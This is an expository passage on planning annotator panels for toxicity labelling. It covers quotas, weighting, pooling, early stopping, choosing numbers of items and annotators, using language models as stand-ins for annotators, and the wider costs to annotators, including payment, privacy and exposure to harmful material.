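A few very active people can also dominate the labels. Fleisig and colleagues point out that organisers often set no limit on how many items one person may label. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators gave an average of 114 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. Capping each person's share of the work prevents this but requires recruiting more people.

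**Quotas** reserve places on every panel. Two places out of fifteen match a group's 13% share and ensure that the group is always represented, without increasing the number of judgements. The organisers may have to wait longer for enough members to sign up, and if they use their own screening questions, they have to pay people who don't qualify. Two people are still a weak guide to a group's opinion. If 70% of the group finds a comment toxic, both will call it toxic only 49% of the time.

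**Oversampling** gives a group more places than its share of the population. Five places out of fifteen, for example, give a more dependable picture of the group's own view. But the full panel would then give the group too much influence over any estimate for the whole population, so the organisers need to weight the votes:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

In this example, each vote from the group counts as 0.13/0.33, or 0.39, and each other vote as 0.87/0.67, or about 1.3. Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The usual measure of the loss is

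effective number of votes = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This gives 12.6, so the organisers learn more about the group but lose the equivalent of 2.4 votes when estimating the population's view.

Quotas for several traits at once soon become impractical. Two genders, two ethnic groups and three age bands make twelve combinations, which leaves one or two of the fifteen annotators in each. Rastogi and colleagues used 30 combinations and needed about 32 ratings per image to get roughly one from each. With one person per combination, researchers can't tell whether a rating reflects the views of older Black women, for example, or only that one woman's habits. It is more realistic to balance each trait separately, with seven or eight women and five people from each age band, and to change the people from one comment to the next.

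### Weighting and pooling after collection

Organisers can also weight labels they already have. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version that copies labels from underrepresented groups. They started with 3,000 real tweets and twelve labels for each, then simulated a population split equally between people more and less likely to call a tweet offensive. A balanced panel had six of each. They removed three of the more sensitive annotators, leaving nine, and counted the labels of the three remaining sensitive annotators twice.

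They trained a language model on each version and measured calibration, meaning how close the model's predicted probabilities came to the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive. Calibration got worse with the unbalanced panels, and copying the missing group's labels restored it. Accuracy, measured by F1, hardly differed between the versions. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not improve calibration across all tweets, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided annotators.

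The copies add no new opinions. Six votes with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2 have an effective number of eight, although the organisers paid for nine. The simulation also favoured the method, because group membership was the only systematic cause of disagreement. Eckman and colleagues note that, with real annotators, weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to the labels. It also requires reliable population figures and honest answers from annotators about themselves.

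Weighting can't help when nobody from a group has labelled a comment. When too few votes carry most of the weight, *proxymate* (2026), a method for checking estimates from imperfect data, recommends collecting more labels from the underrepresented part of the population or making claims about a narrower population.

Statistical pooling offers another remedy. A multilevel model, like the one Homan and colleagues used on chatbot conversations, estimates a group's view of one comment partly from its votes on similar comments. In the simplest version, the weight on the comment's own votes is

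τ² / (τ² + σ²/k)

where k is the number of group members who labelled the comment, σ² is the variance of their votes, and τ² is how much the group's view varies between similar comments. If the group's share of "toxic" votes typically varies by 10 percentage points (τ² = 0.01) and σ² is 0.24, two votes get a weight of only 8%. The other 92% goes to the group's average. With thirteen votes, the comment's own weight rises to 35%.

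Pooling requires no extra judgements and works well for questions such as whether a group is stricter about comments on religion. It works least well for unusual comments. If a comment contains an insult that only the group recognises, the model will pull the estimate towards the group's reaction to ordinary comments. Organisers need more votes from the group on that comment to detect the difference.

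### Spending fewer judgements

The safest saving is to stop collecting votes once the majority can't change. If five annotators are due to label a comment and the first three agree, the other two can't affect the result. A panel of fifteen can stop at eight matching votes. The table shows the average number of votes needed:

| How the pool divides | Planned panel of 5 | Planned panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|
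| 95:5 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| 80:20 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| 60:40 | 4.1 | 12.4 |

This rule never changes the majority label, but it distorts the label distribution. For comments that split annotators 80:20, a full panel of five is unanimous 33% of the time. With early stopping, the recorded votes are unanimous 52% of the time, because the organisers never collect the later votes that might have disagreed. The rule therefore suits projects that need only majority labels.

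Another approach is to start with a few annotators and add more on contested items. In *A Stepwise Analysis of Aggregated Crowdsourced Labels Describing Multimodal Emotional Behaviors*, Burmania and Busso examined 599 videos, each labelled by more than 20 people with one of five options, such as "anger". As they added the labels one at a time, 45% to 50% of the videos kept the same label throughout, while about 10% changed repeatedly. The majority label after 20 votes differed from the result after three on 24% of the videos, and many of these changes only broke ties. Most of the benefit of extra annotators therefore came from a minority of the videos.

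Suppose that 70% of comments divide the pool 95:5 and 30% divide it 60:40. The organisers collect three votes on every comment and twelve more if the first three disagree. This takes an average of 6.8 votes per comment, so 15,000 votes cover about 2,200 comments, compared with 1,000 if every comment received fifteen. About 480 of the 60:40 comments receive fifteen votes, compared with 300 if every comment did.

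But 28% of the contested comments get a unanimous vote in the first stage and so receive no further votes. The first stage is more likely to miss disagreement that comes from a small group. If a group makes up 13% of the pool, none of its members will be among the first three annotators on 66% of comments, so a unanimous vote may only reflect their absence. Organisers can reduce this risk by reserving a first-stage place for a member of the group on comments that concern it, or by sending those comments to a full panel regardless of the early votes.

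In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which judgements would be redundant before anyone made them. They used 196,446 questions about people in street images, such as whether someone was on a bicycle, with about five answers per question. From the annotator's record, the image's record and the type of question, a regression estimated the chance that a particular annotator would disagree with the majority. In a simulation, they skipped judgements for which this chance was above a threshold and checked whether the majority labels changed.

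| Rule | Judgements skipped | Majority labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious threshold | 22.4% | 99.1% |
| Middle threshold | 39.5% | 97.5% |
| Aggressive threshold | 60.9% | 96.4% |
| No prediction | 68.7% | 96.5% |

The rule in the bottom row checked the questions every hour and skipped further answers from known annotators on any question that already had one. It saved more than the aggressive threshold with no greater loss, so the largest savings did not come from prediction.

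The images were also unusually easy to label. Annotators disagreed with the majority on only about 4% of answers, so keeping one random answer per question would have preserved about 96% of the labels with 81% fewer judgements. Doing the same with a toxicity dataset, where votes often split three to two, would change far more labels.

A more serious problem for a varied panel is that Liao and colleagues count every vote against the majority as an error. This is reasonable when the question is whether someone is riding a bicycle. But if the question is whether a comment is toxic, the method would stop assigning comments to members of a minority because they often disagree with the majority. It would also skip votes on the most ambiguous comments, where other organisers would want more. Before using such a method on matters of opinion, organisers should at least exempt the reserved places from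 pruning.

### Choosing N and K from a pilot

Organisers can estimate a good balance between items and annotators from a small pilot study. The standard method is generalizability theory, which researchers developed for educational and psychological tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies it to AI. Suppose annotators rate several chatbots' replies to the same prompts, and the organisers want to know how reliably the average ratings separate the chatbots. They first divide the variance in the pilot ratings into parts:

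- M is the variance between the chatbots' true averages, which the organisers want to measure.
- A comes from chatbots doing better on some prompts than on others.
- B comes from annotators favouring different chatbots.
- C is the remaining variance, including momentary carelessness.

They then calculate how reliable a larger study would be with N prompts and K annotators:

error = A/N + B/K + C/(N × K)

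reliability = M / (M + error)

Adding prompts reduces A's contribution to the error and adding annotators reduces B's. This formula assumes that the same K people rate every prompt. If each prompt has its own annotators, their preferences average out over the whole study, and B is divided by N × K instead of K. In an invented pilot with M = 0.04, A = 0.6, B = 0.02 and C = 1, a budget of 15,000 judgements per chatbot gives these reliabilities:

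| Design | Same people rate everything | New people for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 × 3 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 × 15 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 150 × 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

If the same people rate every prompt, the best number of annotators per prompt, K, is √(budget × B/A), which here gives about 22 annotators and 670 prompts. If each prompt has new annotators, K should be as small as possible. Most projects fall between these two cases. With 300 people making 50 judgements each, the results are close to those in the right-hand column, so the extra start-up time is worth paying for.

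*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports the same kind of tradeoff in essay scoring. One human scorer needed at least four writing prompts of each type to reach the target reliability, while two scorers needed only two. Both designs require four scores per type, but the second halves the amount students have to write.

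Free software such as *GeneralizIT* (2024), a Python package, does the calculations, but a small pilot makes the estimates imprecise. With five annotators, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 70% of the variance, even if their habits follow a bell curve. With twenty, it is about 32%. A useful pilot therefore needs more annotators per item than the final study may need.

The theory measures consistency, so it can't detect a bias that the whole pool shares. The formula above also doesn't account for the annotators' backgrounds. If organisers suspect that groups prefer different chatbots, they should recruit enough annotators from each group for the pilot and estimate the variance due to group differences separately.

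### Language models as substitutes for missing annotators

When a group is hard to recruit, panel designers may consider asking a language model to answer as one of its members. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested how closely such answers resemble real ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes as each person.

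The models predicted typical answers fairly well. Their answers correlated with the estimated average for people with the same profile at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini). Real individuals' answers correlated at only 0.44, because people with the same profile often disagree. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the combined answers of two real people would reach about 0.57 and those of three about 0.65. One simulated answer was therefore about as informative about a profile as two real people's answers, and less informative than three.

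Simulating more people with the same profile adds little. Rerunning a profile produced only 12% of the variation that profiles left unexplained among real people. Profiles also accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. A simulated panel would therefore exaggerate both the agreement within groups and the differences between them. The models' answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the specific person they were imitating.

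These results concern survey attitudes rather than toxicity labels, but they fit Orlikowski and colleagues' earlier finding that traits barely helped a model predict new annotators' labels. Suchecki and Florès also cite a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson in which language models misrepresented identity groups and understated the differences within them.

Suchecki and Florès describe a more encouraging 2025 study by Maier and others, which compared simulated shoppers' responses to ideas for personal-care products with 9,300 real responses. The simulation reproduced the ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same survey twice. But a model can rank products by average appeal without predicting who disagrees.

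*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that models also come close to people's average toxicity ratings without being told to imitate anyone. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences on a seven-point scale, and ten recent models did the same under various instructions. The models' overall averages typically differed from the human average by 0.16 points, but for 83% of the combinations of model and instructions, the average error on individual sentences was more than half a point. A model could therefore replace some panels whose ratings the organisers would average anyway, but the study does not show that it could replace a particular group.

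Models predict a person's judgements better when they are shown examples of that person's past judgements. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to choose between chatbot replies, then showed models up to eight of an annotator's own choices. This improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by up to 9.9 percentage points, with the largest gains when the examples included the annotator's spoken reasons. The method can predict more choices for someone who has already joined a project, but it can't replace someone who was never recruited. It was also less accurate for people who often disagreed with the consensus, and their votes are the hardest to replace.

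A safer use of models is to search a large collection for comments that groups might disagree about. The organisers can then spend their budget for human annotators on those comments and on a random sample to catch what the models missed.

### Costs outside the price per judgement

Prolific's prices apply only when the right people are already on the platform. Small languages and poorer regions often require separate recruitment. *Hotter and Colder* reported that motivating volunteers was a challenge, and participation fell on later tasks. The pool had a good balance of men and women, but more than a third of the annotators had a master's degree, so it did not reflect the wider population's education.

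Labels can be cheap in such places. For *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), annotators of Amharic tweets received $0.03 per tweet, or about 180 Ethiopian birr an hour. At that rate, 15,000 judgements would cost $450. But the organisers also had to write guidelines, train the annotators in person, test them and run a pilot round, and the cost of this work does not shrink with local wages.

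Translating the comments would let more people label them, but it can change the meaning of the comments. A translator may soften an insult or replace a local slur with a general one, and the organisers could mistake the resulting difference in labels for a cultural difference. Translated answer options can also differ in meaning from the originals. Fleisig and colleagues describe research on Venezuelan workers who appeared to mislabel images because Spanish and English words covered slightly different sets of objects. Budgets for international panels should therefore include bilingual reviewers and a trial of the translated instructions.

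Quotas and weights require personal information about annotators. Removing annotators' traits from the published data does not always protect their privacy, because the weight assigned to an annotator can reveal their group. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing weights may raise confidentiality concerns, and that collecting annotators' traits may require approval from an ethics board. Organisers may need to pay for secure storage and restrict access to the full records.

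Annotating toxic material can be harmful, and quotas can concentrate this burden on the people whom the comments attack. In a pool of 300 with 39 members of a targeted group, three reserved places on each of 1,000 panels would mean about 77 comments per member, compared with 46 for everyone else. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more opinions from minority groups can place an undue burden on them, especially if the resulting system does not serve them better. Recruiting more members of the group would spread the work among more people. Reserving places only for comments about the group would reduce the work, but those comments may be the most distressing.

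Having many annotators limits how much each one reads. At a minute per comment, 50 comments take less than an hour. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) hired four people at $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, or roughly 160 hours each. The researchers obtained separate ethics approvals because of the possible risks to mental health. A small team can discuss difficult cases, which may improve consistency, but each member sees much more harmful material.

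Organisers can reduce the pressure on annotators to continue. On Mechanical Turk, *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) set no minimum session length or number of tweets, and paid for all completed work, including work later discarded. But its workers earned an average of only $6 an hour, and people who depend on the income may not feel free to stop. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls relying on the platform as a full-time job after a serious illness, with "no meaningful choice" about accepting low pay. A budget for a large panel labelling toxic comments should include enough money for breaks, support and full payment to anyone who leaves early.
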